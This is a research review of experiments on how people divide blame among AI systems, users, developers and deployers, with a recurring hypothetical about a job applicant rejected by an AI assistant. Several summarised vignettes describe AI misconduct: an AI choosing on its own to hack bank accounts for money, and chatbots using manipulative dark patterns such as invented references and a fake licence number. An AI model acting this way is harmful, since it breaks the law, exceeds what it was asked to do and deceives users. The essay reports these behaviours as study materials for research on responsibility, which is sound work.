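Calling a machine an "autonomous robot" can increase the blame people assign to it. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) used 24 short accident stories, each written in two versions, one about an "autonomous robot" and the other about a "machine". In one story, a metal rod that the device is moving impales a car plant worker in the shoulder. The 145 participants in the first study rated the robot about 0.3 points higher than the machine on seven-point scales for both agency and blame. The second study found similar results, and the label did not change how much feeling people attributed to the device.

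People who attributed more agency to a device also blamed it more. Dawtry and Callan conclude that the label raised perceived agency, which in turn raised blame, but they did not test whether blame raised perceived agency instead. In their third study, participants assigned more agency and blame to a military robot involved in a civilian's death when the robot was more sophisticated. In the first and third studies, blaming the robot more did not reduce blame for the humans responsible for its safe operation.

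Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, made AI systems seem more human by giving them biographies. In the second study, 163 participants read about an AI that either allocated vaccines unfairly or censored important news. For half of them, the AI was an unnamed program. For the others, it was Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee, has a dog and loves Star Wars. In the third study, which had 101 participants, the AI showed violent videos to a small child. The human-like version was Tony, who plays the guitar and "can make intentional decisions".

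The second study used a separate seven-point scale for each party's fault. In the third, participants divided 100 percent of the responsibility among five parties. The averages were:

| Party | Fault, 1–7: biography | Fault, 1–7: no biography | Share of 100%: biography | Share of 100%: no biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.03 | 2.36 | 10.20 | 5.82 |
| Programmer | 6.13 | 5.78 | 25.37 | 22.54 |
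| Company | 6.04 | 5.63 | 23.20 | 29.46 |
| AI management team | not included | not included | 30.14 | 31.02 |
| Government | 5.23 | 5.02 | 11.10 | 11.16 |

In both studies, the AI received more blame when it had a biography. The company's share fell only when blame across the parties had to add up to 100. When each party's blame was rated on a separate scale, the average for every human party was slightly higher in the biography group, though none of those differences was reliable.

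The third study is weaker evidence than the second. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction and so halve the p-value. With the usual two-tailed tests, the p-values for the AI and the company would be about 0.08 and 0.09, above the standard 0.05 cutoff. Joo also had not predicted which party would benefit, and so had little basis for testing the company in only one direction.

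Neither biography looks much like a reasoning trace. Tony's includes a statement about his decisions, but Tay's is mostly about hobbies, and it still raised ratings of both agency and experience. In Joo's first study, which had no biographies, each extra point of perceived experience was associated with about four more percentage points of responsibility for the AI, compared with about one for agency. Displays of "thinking" that make a chatbot seem warm might therefore increase blame even if they don't increase perceived choice. But Dawtry and Callan's label increased blame without changing perceived experience, so perceived experience can't be the whole explanation.

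### When the AI chooses the means

The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* vary choice more directly, by changing who decides to hack bank accounts. Later versions swap the roles, so that an AI gives the instruction and a human does the hacking. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100:

| What happens | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
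|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI sets the goal and chooses to hack | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

The AI performs the same act in the first two rows, but its blame rating is 27 points higher when it picks the method itself. Letting it also set the goal makes no further difference. Another obvious reason for the human's much lower rating in the second row is that this human never asked for anything illegal.

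This evidence suggests that people blame an AI for choosing how to carry out an innocent instruction. The recruiter who asks the assistant to "find the best candidates" is in a similar position to the user who asks only for money. But as in the crash study, participants read about the AI's decision as a stated fact, so a reasoning trace could have a much smaller effect.

People also blame a human more than an AI for the same choice. The human who chose to hack received 94 points of blame, while the AI that did the same received 74. The researchers suggest that people see humans as freer to depart from an instruction.

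Another experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the pair had chosen the method themselves, participants blamed both heavily, but gave the tool more blame (79 points) than the language model (70). This is relevant to Novak because a trace shows the planning, while the recruiter sends the rejection.

### People who take responsibility on themselves

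The participants in the hacking experiments judged strangers, but people may judge differently when they share the blame. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) examined this in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, using stories about a bank. In their first study, 302 participants imagined processing loans with either an AI or a colleague. An audit then found that the team had discriminated against applicants, but did not establish which member was at fault. Participants used a slider to split the responsibility between themselves and their partner.

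Participants took an average of 47.8 out of 100 points of responsibility when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague. So they accepted more responsibility when working with an AI, though they still put slightly more than half on it. In the third study, about loans that customers could not afford to repay, participants took an average of 58.9 points with an AI and 48.5 with a colleague.

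Onlookers showed the same pattern. In the second study, 602 people judged a team they did not belong to. They gave the human employee about 65 points when the partner was an AI, and between 51 and 54 when it was another employee. The seriousness of the mistake made no reliable difference.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague would, and this difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which having an AI partner raised the responsibility they assigned to the human. The fourth study found no sign that mind perception explained the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people can consider an AI clever and still see it as limited by its instructions and its role in the team.

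If that is right, a trace that makes the assistant seem more autonomous could make the recruiter feel less responsible. The evidence for this is indirect. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The slider also ran from a person at one end to the AI or colleague at the other, so participants could not use it to blame the bank.

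Other research suggests the opposite. Joo cites a study by Dong and Bocian in which people assigned more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. Also, people who only imagine working at a bank face no consequences for accepting responsibility, whereas a recruiter who accepts responsibility for Novak's rejection may have to explain it to a manager.

### Responsibility without a chooser

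People can hold an AI partly responsible even when they see it as a tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 participants about stories in which a driver had an AI assistant in the car. The human did all the driving, and the assistant could only warn, by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. In some stories, the assistant was switched off. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each party was responsible, from −100 to 100.

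After a crash, an active assistant scored 47 points higher than an inactive one. The driver scored 28 points lower when the assistant was active, but still well above the assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, an active assistant scored 137 points higher than an inactive one, level with the driver. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, and people strongly agreed in every version that it was a tool.

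Longin and colleagues then ran the same crash stories with 194 new participants, but replaced the AI assistant with an ordinary warning device. Whether the device was on or off had no reliable effect on how responsible participants rated it. The driver's rating was still 17 points lower with the device on, but this difference was not reliable in the main analysis, so the result for the driver is less clear. The AI label seems to have affected the assistant's rating more than the driver's.

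A vibrating steering wheel does not deliberate or have visible alternatives. So the assistant in Novak's case could attract some responsibility even if its users saw no reasoning. An experiment on traces would need a group that sees only the recommendation, to separate the effect of the trace from the effect of the AI label.

Responsibility is also hard to measure. Malle and colleagues leave it out of their model because researchers have used the word to mean causing an event, having a duty, acting intentionally and deserving blame. A participant who calls the warning system responsible may mean only that it contributed to the outcome. The system's much higher responsibility score when nobody crashed suggests that people were partly giving it credit.

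### Whether blame is a fixed sum

If blame were a fixed sum, a trace that led users to blame the assistant more would lead them to blame someone else less. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) used stories in which humans and machines acted independently and contributed to the same harm, in settings such as driving and medicine. Across three studies with 628 participants in total, people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, blame towards one party reduced blame towards the other, a pattern that resembles a fixed sum.

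Other experiments show people blaming several parties heavily at once. In the self-driving car study by Stojilović and colleagues, participants gave about 73 points out of 100 to the car, 70.9 to the programmer, 68.4 to the taxi company and 65.7 to the manufacturer, for a total of nearly 280. When a human was driving, the taxi company got only 34.8 and the driver's instructor 21.1. Participants blamed even the injured person slightly more when the car drove itself.

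Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents in a Mental Health Context*, found a similar spread of blame. Their 298 participants read about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after talking to an AI or human therapist. When the therapist was human and uncaring, participants blamed the therapist far more than the supervisor or the clinician who had recommended the service. When the therapist was an AI, the blame it received did not differ reliably from that of its developer or the clinician, however caring it had been. Average blame across the three parties was higher in the AI version.

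*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that blame is not a fixed total divided among the parties. It reports two experiments with 780 participants. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. The second experiment varied whether the system had been designed to respond to the right considerations and remain traceable to someone who understood it. When the system was badly designed, participants held the IT staff and the hospital's board more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse less responsible.

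Joo's results suggest that the response format partly explains why blame sometimes seems to move, since the company benefited only when participants had to divide 100 percent of the blame. But format doesn't explain everything. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared human drivers and soldiers with autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. As the humans became less involved in the harm, participants blamed them less and blamed manufacturers and technology executives more, whether they rated blame freely or divided up a total.

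The hacking experiments also rated each party's blame on a separate scale, and blame for one party still fell when another was added. When the AI had chosen to hack, splitting it into a language model and a tool reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28. Adding a careless developer also reduced the user's blame but left the AI's largely unchanged. A fixed total of blame would not predict that the developer's share would come only from the user, the other human.

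One possible explanation, based on the path model, is that new information about one party can change how people answer questions about another. When the story split the AI in two, ratings of how well the user could have foreseen the hacking fell from 42 to 18, and someone who could not foresee a harm has a good excuse. The researchers offer a different explanation, that people spread responsibility over however many parties they see. The path model has no rule for dividing blame, and Malle explicitly sets aside the question of who is to blame among several candidates.

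For Novak, this means a trace could raise or lower the recruiter's blame. It could make the assistant look like an independent agent and the recruiter look less involved. But a recruiter who reads the trace learns about the gap, and so can't use ignorance as an excuse. Separate ratings could show which effect was larger, if the experimenters also told participants whether the recruiter had read the trace.

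### Who absorbs the blame

In December 2020, Stanford Medical Center left most of its resident physicians off the priority list for COVID-19 vaccines. The list included only 7 of more than 1,300 residents, many of whom were treating patients on the front line, but it did include some administrators and remote workers. According to Joo, the leadership apologised and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms". Some of the protesting doctors held signs saying "We don't trust them" while chanting "Algorithm sucks".

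Joo uses the term "moral scapegoating" for blaming one party to deflect responsibility from another. A company that deploys an AI decides what the system is for, what instructions it receives and who checks its work. But if the AI seems to make its own decisions, the company can present a bad result as the AI's choice. Visible reasoning could make this easier, because it shows users a first-person account of the decision.

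So far, the evidence that this works is weak. In Joo's third study, the company's share of responsibility was about 6 percentage points lower when the AI had a biography, but that result depends on a lenient statistical test. The company still received more than twice as much responsibility as the AI. Joo's participants were also outsiders who, unlike the company's managers, had no reason to protect it.

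A human operator who has little control over an automated system can also take the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company behind it. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this role, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Novak's recruiter fits the description fairly well, with one afternoon for forty applications but formal authority over every decision.

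Qiao and colleagues use the term with the roles reversed, making the machine the crumple zone. They cite an experiment by Hohenstein and Jung in which people communicated online with help from an AI chatbot. When a conversation went wrong, people could blame the chatbot and keep trusting each other.

The hospital experiments partly support Elish's concern. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether the nurse had to authorise every decision or could only step in when necessary, but ratings differed sharply when no human could intervene. Having the right to intervene, even if rarely used, may therefore be enough for a person to be held responsible. But the nurse did not shield the board from blame, since the board received more of it when the design was bad. For a true crumple zone, the board would have to escape blame it would otherwise have received.

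Novak's trace mentions the assistant, as "I", and the recruiter, who could ask about the gap. It does not mention the manager who bought the tool or whoever decided that one person should review forty applications in an afternoon, so a reader might overlook them. But in Joo's second study, where the stories described only the AI's actions in any detail, participants still rated the company's fault at about 6 out of 7.

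## How an AI's explanation changes who is blamed

Most of the experiments on autonomy told participants what an AI had done but not why. A reasoning trace gives reasons, so experiments in which an AI explains its decisions are closer to what Novak's recruiter sees. Some researchers expected such explanations to shift responsibility back to the people behind a system, while others expected them to make the system itself look answerable.

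### Two opposite expectations

Explainable AI is a field that tries to make a system's workings clear to a particular audience. Some models are simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a formula that adds up a few weighted scores. For more complicated models, developers can add a post-hoc explanation, such as a note naming the part of an application that counted most. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, describe accountability as one of the field's main hopes. The hope is that if people can see why a system made a decision, humans keep meaningful control over it and others can trace responsibility back to them. In Novak's case, an investigator given a reason such as "no payroll experience in the past fourteen months" could ask who set that requirement and why the recruiter didn't question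 it.

Lima and colleagues predict that explanation could instead shift blame towards the machine. They start from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's account of blame as a response to someone's reasons. If a friend misses your wedding because a better party came up, the reason hurts more than the absence and changes how you see the friendship. When an AI states its reasons, people can judge it in the same way. Someone who finds the reasons bad may blame the AI for them, even if a machine is not a suitable thing to blame.

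Lima and colleagues also suggest two psychological reasons why an explanation could increase the blame a machine receives. First, people judge whether an act was intentional partly from the beliefs and desires behind it, and an explanation can seem to reveal these. Second, an explained system may look more capable, because people tend to overtrust systems that explain themselves. Under the path model, an agent that seems capable of preventing a harm attracts more blame for failing to. Lima and colleagues say that people already blame machines to some degree and that reasons could add to this blame, but they don't say that explanation alone makes a machine blameworthy.

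People could also blame the person harmed by the decision. Some systems give counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, such as "with payroll work in the past year, you would have had an interview". These are meant to help people contest a decision or do better next time, but they can also make it seem that the applicant controlled the outcome. Novak can't go back and work during her parent's illness. The statement in the raw trace that there could be an ordinary reason for the gap "but the application doesn't give one" has a similar effect. A reader might see leaving out the reason as Novak's mistake.

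Lima and colleagues worry that developers could use explanations to shift blame onto algorithms. They borrow the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a suspect act by attributing it to an algorithm. Developers choose what an explanation contains, so they can make the algorithm prominent and leave themselves out. The paper recommends models that people can inspect directly over post-hoc explanations. Where a post-hoc explanation is necessary, the paper advises against stressing the algorithm's role as an agent. A first-person reasoning trace stresses that role by attributing nearly every decision to "I".

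### A rejection letter with and without a reason

Three of the four researchers, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, tested the prediction in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). They ran three studies with 1,153 participants in the United States, who read about a harmful decision as onlookers.

In the first study, 209 people read about Taylor, a recent graduate who applies for a job at a software firm called Systemy. The firm uses an AI to decide whom to hire, and Taylor receives a rejection email. Some participants read an email that gave no reason. Others read that the AI "has decided this because you do not have the necessary experience". A third group read that the AI had decided this because Taylor was a woman. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI, its developer and Systemy deserved. The researchers call Systemy the "user", but it is the deployer because it put the AI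 to work. The story has no recruiter whose job is to check the AI's recommendations.

The other two studies, with 406 and 538 participants, used scenarios set in a hospital emergency room. An AI classifies a patient as non-critical, and the patient waits eight hours. In half the versions a doctor then prescribes medication, and in the other half the patient dies. The AI gives no reason, a medical one (no pre-existing conditions) or a discriminatory one. The discriminatory reason was the patient's gender in the second study, and either gender or race in the third.

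Adding an ordinary reason lowered the AI's average blame by 0.57 points in the hiring study and 0.58 in the second study, and raised it by 0.14 in the third, but none of these differences was reliable. Blame for the developer and deployer changed by at most about 0.3 points, and these changes were not reliable either. Participants did notice the explanations, since their ratings of how much the system had explained itself were 1.5 to 2.1 points higher when it gave an ordinary reason.

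These results don't support either expectation, because an ordinary reason neither returned responsibility to the humans nor moved it to the AI. The hiring study is particularly hard to reconcile with the 2022 prediction. Participants who received a reason also read that the AI "has decided", a verb that presents it as an agent, while the plain rejection didn't mention the AI. Yet the participants given a reason blamed the AI, if anything, less on average.

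A discriminatory reason mostly increased the blame placed on people. Compared with no reason, it raised the developer's blame by 1.74, 0.70 and 1.00 points across the three studies, and Systemy's by 1.16. The hospital's blame rose by only about 0.3 points in each of the later studies. Neither increase was reliable, but the researchers' combined analysis of all three studies found an increase for the deployer. The AI's blame stayed within about 0.1 points of its level without a reason. In the second study, the AI received 0.67 points more blame for the sexist reason than for the medical one, mostly because the medical reason lowered its blame.

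Participants seem to have treated a sexist reason as evidence about the people who built the system. Lima and colleagues (2023) suggest that blame depends on control. Developers control how a system reaches and explains its decisions, while deployers control where it is used and therefore how much harm it can do. The effect of the patient's death fits this fairly well, since it raised the hospital's blame by about 0.8 points in both studies and the developer's by about half a point. But it also raised the AI's blame, by 0.6 and 0.8 points, so participants were willing to blame the AI more when the result was worse, even though a sexist reason did not increase its blame.

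One possible explanation, which the researchers take from earlier work on algorithmic discrimination, is that people think machines lack the mental capacity for prejudice. Someone who believes this would see a sexist sentence from an AI as a result of its design. If the same holds for reasoning traces, a trace that revealed an unfair criterion in Novak's case would increase blame on the companies more than on the assistant.

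### Whether people think a machine can be blamed

Participants also explained their ratings in a sentence or two, and Lima and colleagues (2023) sorted 993 of these comments by theme. People who mentioned the AI's own role, such as "the AI made the judgment", gave it about 1.8 points more blame than people who didn't. Those who rejected the idea of blaming it, for example because "blame cannot be assigned to software", gave it 1.4 points less. Those who mentioned its programming gave it about one point less.

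A statistical model that included these themes explained 44 percent of the variation in how much participants blamed the AI, compared with 3 percent without them. The researchers conclude that people first decide whether a machine is a suitable thing to blame, and that this decision matters more than what the machine did. The true effect may be smaller, though, because participants wrote the comments to justify ratings they had just given. For example, if someone gives the AI the maximum blame rating and then writes "the system is to blame", the comment only restates the rating.

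If people do hold a settled view on this, a trace would have to overcome it before it could greatly change how much they blame the AI. The third study includes a small test of how settled the view is. Half the participants read that the AI had learned from past cases "without explicit rules" from its developers. This barely changed how much control they thought the developer had over the decision, and the researchers dropped the comparison. But this was only one sentence of background, and a page in which an assistant appears to argue with itself about Novak's application might be more persuasive.

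Participants who pointed to the AI's role also blamed its developer slightly more, by about 0.3 points. This suggests that developers can't expect to escape blame by shifting it onto the AI. Some people may see the AI and its developer as more or less the same party, or they may hold the developer responsible for the AI as they would a manager for an employee.

The questionnaire also measured perceived choice directly. Participants rated to what extent "the AI system could have made a different decision" and how intentional the decision was. The paper doesn't report how those ratings differed between the groups, but the researchers released their data, so anyone could use them to check whether a one-sentence reason makes an AI seem to have had a choice.

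An older experiment, *Who Should I Blame* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), examined how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect whom people blame. As Lima and colleagues (2023) describe the result, people instead blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake. In Novak's case, the assistant's explanation would protect the recruiter from some of the blame. This goes against the hope that explanations keep humans responsible, but it doesn't show that the blame moved to the machine.

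### People who had used the AI

Taylor's story has no one like the recruiter, who worked with the AI and acted on its advice. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) studied people in roughly that position. Participants imagined picking mushrooms for a meal and used an app called Forestly, which classified each mushroom in a series of photos as edible or not.

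The first study had 410 participants and 15 photographs. About half saw only the app's classification. The others also saw a heat map marking the parts of the photograph that mattered most to the classification, and similar example images. Everyone then imagined giving a friend a mushroom that the AI had recommended, which turned out to be poisonous and made the friend ill. Participants rated their own blame and the AI's from 1 to 7.

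People who had seen the explanations blamed the AI less (3.72 versus 4.15) and themselves slightly more (5.53 versus 5.34), but the second difference was not reliable.

Leichtmann and colleagues considered two ways an explanation might affect blame. It could make the AI seem more capable of preventing the mistake, which would increase the blame it receives, as Lima and colleagues predicted in 2022. Or it could give users a chance to spot the mistake themselves. If the heat map highlights a patch of grass instead of the mushroom, users have been warned and can less easily make the AI a scapegoat. The fall in the AI's blame is more consistent with the second idea, but that idea also implies that users should blame themselves more, which the researchers didn't clearly find.

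The second study, with 501 participants and ten mushrooms, tested each type of explanation separately. One group saw heat maps, one saw example images, one saw highlighted regions with text labels for what the system had detected there, and one saw no explanation. This time the AI's average blame was 4.72 without an explanation and between 4.53 and 4.62 with one, and none of the differences was reliable. People who saw example images blamed themselves more, at 4.95 compared with 4.61, but this difference was no longer reliable after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

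In both studies, participants saw explanations for the mushrooms in the photographs, but the poisonous mushroom appeared only in the story, without a heat map or example image. The experiments therefore measured whether experience with an app that gives explanations changes blame for a later mistake. They didn't measure how people react to the particular reason behind that mistake, which the recruiter would see in Novak's trace.

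The second study also asked participants whether the AI had free will, intentions, a mind of its own and the ability to make its own decisions. None of these beliefs was reliably related to how much they blamed it. People did blame the AI more if they thought it was responsible for its actions (a correlation of 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and those who thought so were also more likely to think it could make its own decisions (0.33). Leichtmann and colleagues describe this as an indirect link between mind perception and blame. The link is weak, since believing that the AI could make its own decisions had almost no correlation with blaming it (0.04).

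This is some of the most relevant evidence on whether perceived choice leads to blame, and it counts against the idea. But a mushroom classifier gives people little reason to think about choice. Participants rated its free will at 1.8 out of 5, and few people would think it intended harm. People's opinions could vary more about a system that writes about its options, which would make any link between perceived choice and blame easier to detect.

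Blame for the AI was strongly correlated with blame for its developers (0.63) but not with self-blame (0.01). This suggests that participants generally didn't use the AI as a scapegoat, since those who blamed it more didn't blame themselves less. A few wrote things like "[the AI] told me to pick the mushroom", but most blamed more than one party.

### The size of the effects

The studies used different scales, so the table compares them using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Each figure compares an explanation with no explanation. A minus sign means that people assigned less blame when there was an explanation, and a dagger marks a reliable difference. The figures for the hiring and hospital studies are calculated from the published averages and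 standard deviations.

| Study and explanation | AI | Developer | Deployer | Participant's own blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, ordinary reason | −0.26 | +0.14 | −0.01 | – |
| Hospital (study 2), ordinary reason | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.12 | – |
| Hospital (study 3), ordinary reason | +0.07 | +0.08 | +0.03 | – |
| Hiring, discriminatory reason | −0.03 | +1.05† | +0.63† | – |
| Hospital (study 2), discriminatory reason | +0.04 | +0.43† | +0.22 | – |
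| Hospital (study 3), discriminatory reason | +0.06 | +0.60† | +0.19 | – |
| Mushrooms (study 1), heat map and examples | −0.25† | – | – | +0.14 |
| Mushrooms (study 2), heat map | −0.12 | – | – | +0.07 |
| Mushrooms (study 2), examples | −0.06 | – | – | +0.25 |
| Mushrooms (study 2), labelled regions | −0.08 | – | – | +0.10 |

The AI's blame fell by almost the same amount in the hiring study (0.26) as in the first mushroom study (0.25), although only the mushroom result was reliable. The mushroom study had about 200 people in each group. The hiring study had about 70, which was enough to detect a medium effect but could easily miss a small one. The two papers' results therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest.

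In an average of Lima and colleagues' three studies, weighted towards the larger ones, an ordinary reason lowered the AI's blame by about 0.11. The margin of error runs from a reduction of 0.25 to an increase of 0.03. The mushroom results also suggest a reduction, although the three estimates from the second study share a comparison group and so aren't independent. An ordinary explanation probably lowers blame for the AI slightly or has no effect. A sizeable increase, which the 2022 prediction requires, looks unlikely for explanations of this kind.

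People blame the developer more when the AI gives a discriminatory reason, and the increase ranges from moderate to very large. It was largest in the hiring study, where the AI rejects a woman and says in the letter that her gender is the reason. Lima and colleagues chose a blatant reason so that everyone would recognise it as discrimination. They point out that real systems usually discriminate less directly, through information related to gender or race. For example, an AI that penalises employment gaps may disadvantage carers without mentioning them in its trace, and readers would have to work out the unfairness for themselves.

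### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A reason can explain an act without excusing it. "I hit him because he took my parking space" explains the act but makes it seem worse. Malle and Phillips (2023) separate justifying an act from explaining it, and the distinction makes sense of many of the results in these experiments.

*Justifiability and AI*, a philosophical paper, distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A good explanation needs motivating reasons, which are the ones that moved the agent to act, while a good justification needs only normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of the act. The paper argues that explanations added after the fact can't supply an AI's motivating reasons, because they only approximate what the model did, but that people can still establish whether there were good grounds for its decision. It concludes that people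 can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

In Taylor's case, "because you are a woman" explains the rejection without justifying it, while "You do not have the necessary experience" could both explain and justify it. So when Lima and colleagues compared an ordinary reason with silence, they changed both whether the AI gave a reason and whether the decision had an apparent justification. Participants don't seem to have found the justification very convincing, since an ordinary reason did not reliably make the decision seem fairer in any of the three studies. A recent graduate applying for a junior job can hardly have much experience. A stronger justification might have reduced blame more.

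The same distinction applies to Novak's raw trace. The number of applicants explains why the assistant didn't suggest a phone call, but it is a weak justification, because a busy afternoon is the employer's problem, not Novak's. An equally long trace with a better reason could reduce blame.

Most readers can't tell whether the stated reason really produced the decision, so a company could justify a decision with a respectable reason that the model didn't use. Lima and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that a developer could avoid blame for discrimination by designing explanations that hide an unfair criterion.

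### A robot that names the option it rejected

None of those explanations mentioned an alternative, but a robot in an example from *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) does mention one. The robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. It has a rule to leave the shop with everything the person wants and a rule never to leave with anything it hasn't paid for. The second rule always takes priority, however much the robot could gain by breaking it. The robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

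Someone then asks the robot why it didn't leave with everything. It answers that it could have, "but that would have broken more important rules". If the person asks how, it describes taking both items and paying only for the watch. If they ask why that would have been worse, it says that leaving with glasses it hasn't bought is worse than leaving without the watch.

To produce these answers, the program searches for another sequence of actions in which the robot would have done what the person asks about. It then measures how badly each sequence breaks the rules. If no such sequence exists, the robot answers that doing so was impossible, as it does when someone asks why it didn't buy both items. The explanation is post-hoc, because the program constructs the alternative only after someone asks, but it compares the alternative with the actual decision using the same rules that produced that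 decision. In a language model's trace, by contrast, the alternative appears before the answer, but the comparison in the text may not have determined that answer.

Kasenberg and colleagues showed 89 people five conversations with the robot, in one of three versions. In the full version, the robot named alternatives and rules in ordinary English. In the vague version, it gave replies such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules", without saying what the alternative was. The clumsy version gave the same information as the full one, but in logic barely translated into English. People who read the full version understood the robot's replies and how it made decisions better than people who read either of the others.

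They also trusted it more to follow norms, but the difference was reliable only against the clumsy version. The advantage over the vague version, the comparison relevant to stated alternatives, narrowly missed the usual cutoff for significance (p = 0.060). Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the alternatives alone, because the full version was longer and also stated the robot's rules. Participants rated understanding and trust but not blame, as nothing had gone wrong in the story.

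The robot also had an excellent reason for leaving the watch behind. The alternative was theft, so naming it makes the robot look principled. Novak's assistant names an alternative that would have taken the recruiter ten minutes and prevented the harm. The two explanations could easily have opposite effects on blame, because naming a worse alternative makes an agent look better, while naming an obviously better one makes it look worse.

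Another of the robot's answers describes something closer to a free choice. Asked why it bought the glasses, the robot says it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, since the watch would have been just as good. If the glasses then fell apart, the owner would know that the robot had another option and no particular reason to reject it. Under the path model, this shouldn't add much blame, because the robot couldn't have foreseen the fault. The case would be a useful test because people would know the robot had an alternative but see no sign that it had been careless.

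Leichtmann and colleagues describe their heat maps as "recommend and defend" explanations, in which a system gives an answer and supports it. They suggest that users might resent a system that defends a bad recommendation and blame it more. An explanation that covers the rejected options would make mistakes easier to notice and give users more control, but it would also leave them with more responsibility. Novak's raw trace combines the two approaches, showing the recruiter the option of a phone call and then giving reasons against it. The recruiter could feel informed about the call or talked out of it, and would probably assign blame differently in each case.

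### When people can't see the reasoning

The lack of an explanation might also affect blame. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about manipulative chatbot behaviour, which the researchers call dark patterns. Participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one in each of eleven scenarios and said who was responsible for the manipulation.

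In a scenario about opaque reasoning, a chatbot supported its answer with academic references that it had probably invented, and participants couldn't see how it had arrived at them. Thirteen participants held the model responsible, eleven the company and two the user. In another scenario, a chatbot claimed professional authority and cited a licence number, and 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user.

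Participants seem to have considered whether somebody had planned the behaviour. A fake licence looks like a design decision, and one participant said the company had intentionally made the model do it. Invented references look more like a fault in the model, and one participant said of that scenario that "the model itself might have bias". Shi and colleagues also report that company disclaimers made responsibility harder to assign, and that some participants couldn't decide whom to blame.

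The interviews can't establish whether hidden reasoning makes people blame the model, or whether revealing it would shift the blame back to the company. The two scenarios differed in far more than whether the reasoning was visible, the sample was small, and no participants judged responsibility for the same invented references with a trace attached. The scenario with the invented references is also an odd example of hidden reasoning, since users could find most of what was wrong with the reply by looking up the references it gave.

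The interviews suggest that to implicate a company, a trace would have to point to a decision somebody there had made. A company policy on employment gaps, cited in Novak's trace, would show readers such a decision. If the trace included only the assistant's reasoning about forty applicants, readers might regard the rejection as a quirk of the model, much as the participants did with the invented references.

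### From a short reason to a page of deliberation

A heat map has no words, and Taylor's rejection letter gives one short reason. In Novak's raw trace, the AI raises a doubt, considers a phone call and then gives an excuse for not making it. Taylor's letter contains no comparable evidence that the AI could have foreseen or prevented a mistake. An ordinary reason didn't raise the AI's blame, but we can infer little from that about what evidence of foresight would do.

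Traces are full of language that describes the AI as having mental states ("I could put her forward", "so I'll reject her"), and this wording may affect blame. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports that when participants read stories that described a robot as having mental states, they held it more responsible for bad results than for good ones. The researchers then removed the wording and also clarified their question about responsibility, and the pattern reversed. Participants gave robots more praise and saw more intention when things went well. Because both changes were made at once, it is unclear how much the wording contributed. An experimenter could test its effect in traces by rewriting a trace as a checklist with the same facts.

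Seeing a chatbot weigh consequences may make people view it more as a moral agent. PsyPost reports an experiment in which, when the stakes were high, participants credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency than a warm one. They did so particularly when it weighed serious consequences and recommended a difficult trade-off. The chatbot did this weighing in its advice, but a reasoning trace might contain similar content. However, seeing an AI as a moral agent isn't the same as blaming it, and the mushroom study shows that people can think an AI makes its own decisions without blaming it more.

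A missing reason can also cause problems, because people come up with their own. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch study the hidden risks and bad intentions that people imagine when a person or robot makes an overly generous offer without explaining it well. In earlier experiments, the person or robot offered someone a cookie along with two dollars and explained that it had eaten cookies with friends, which Lebrun and colleagues note is implausible for a robot. A reasoning trace could have the same problem. A recruiter might accept that an assistant compared two employment histories but become suspicious if it claimed to have a bad feeling about one.

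A bigger obstacle to applying the hiring results to Novak's recruiter is that Taylor receives the reason after the decision, when nobody can act on it, while the recruiter can read the trace beforehand and is best placed to decide. How people rated Systemy, a whole company, is a poor guide to how they would judge one employee who had seen a warning.

The mushroom pickers' ratings of their own blame are closer. In all four comparisons, people who had seen explanations blamed themselves a little more, but no difference was reliable after correction. A heat map is a much vaguer warning than a sentence about a phone interview, so reading a trace might affect recruiters' self-blame more.

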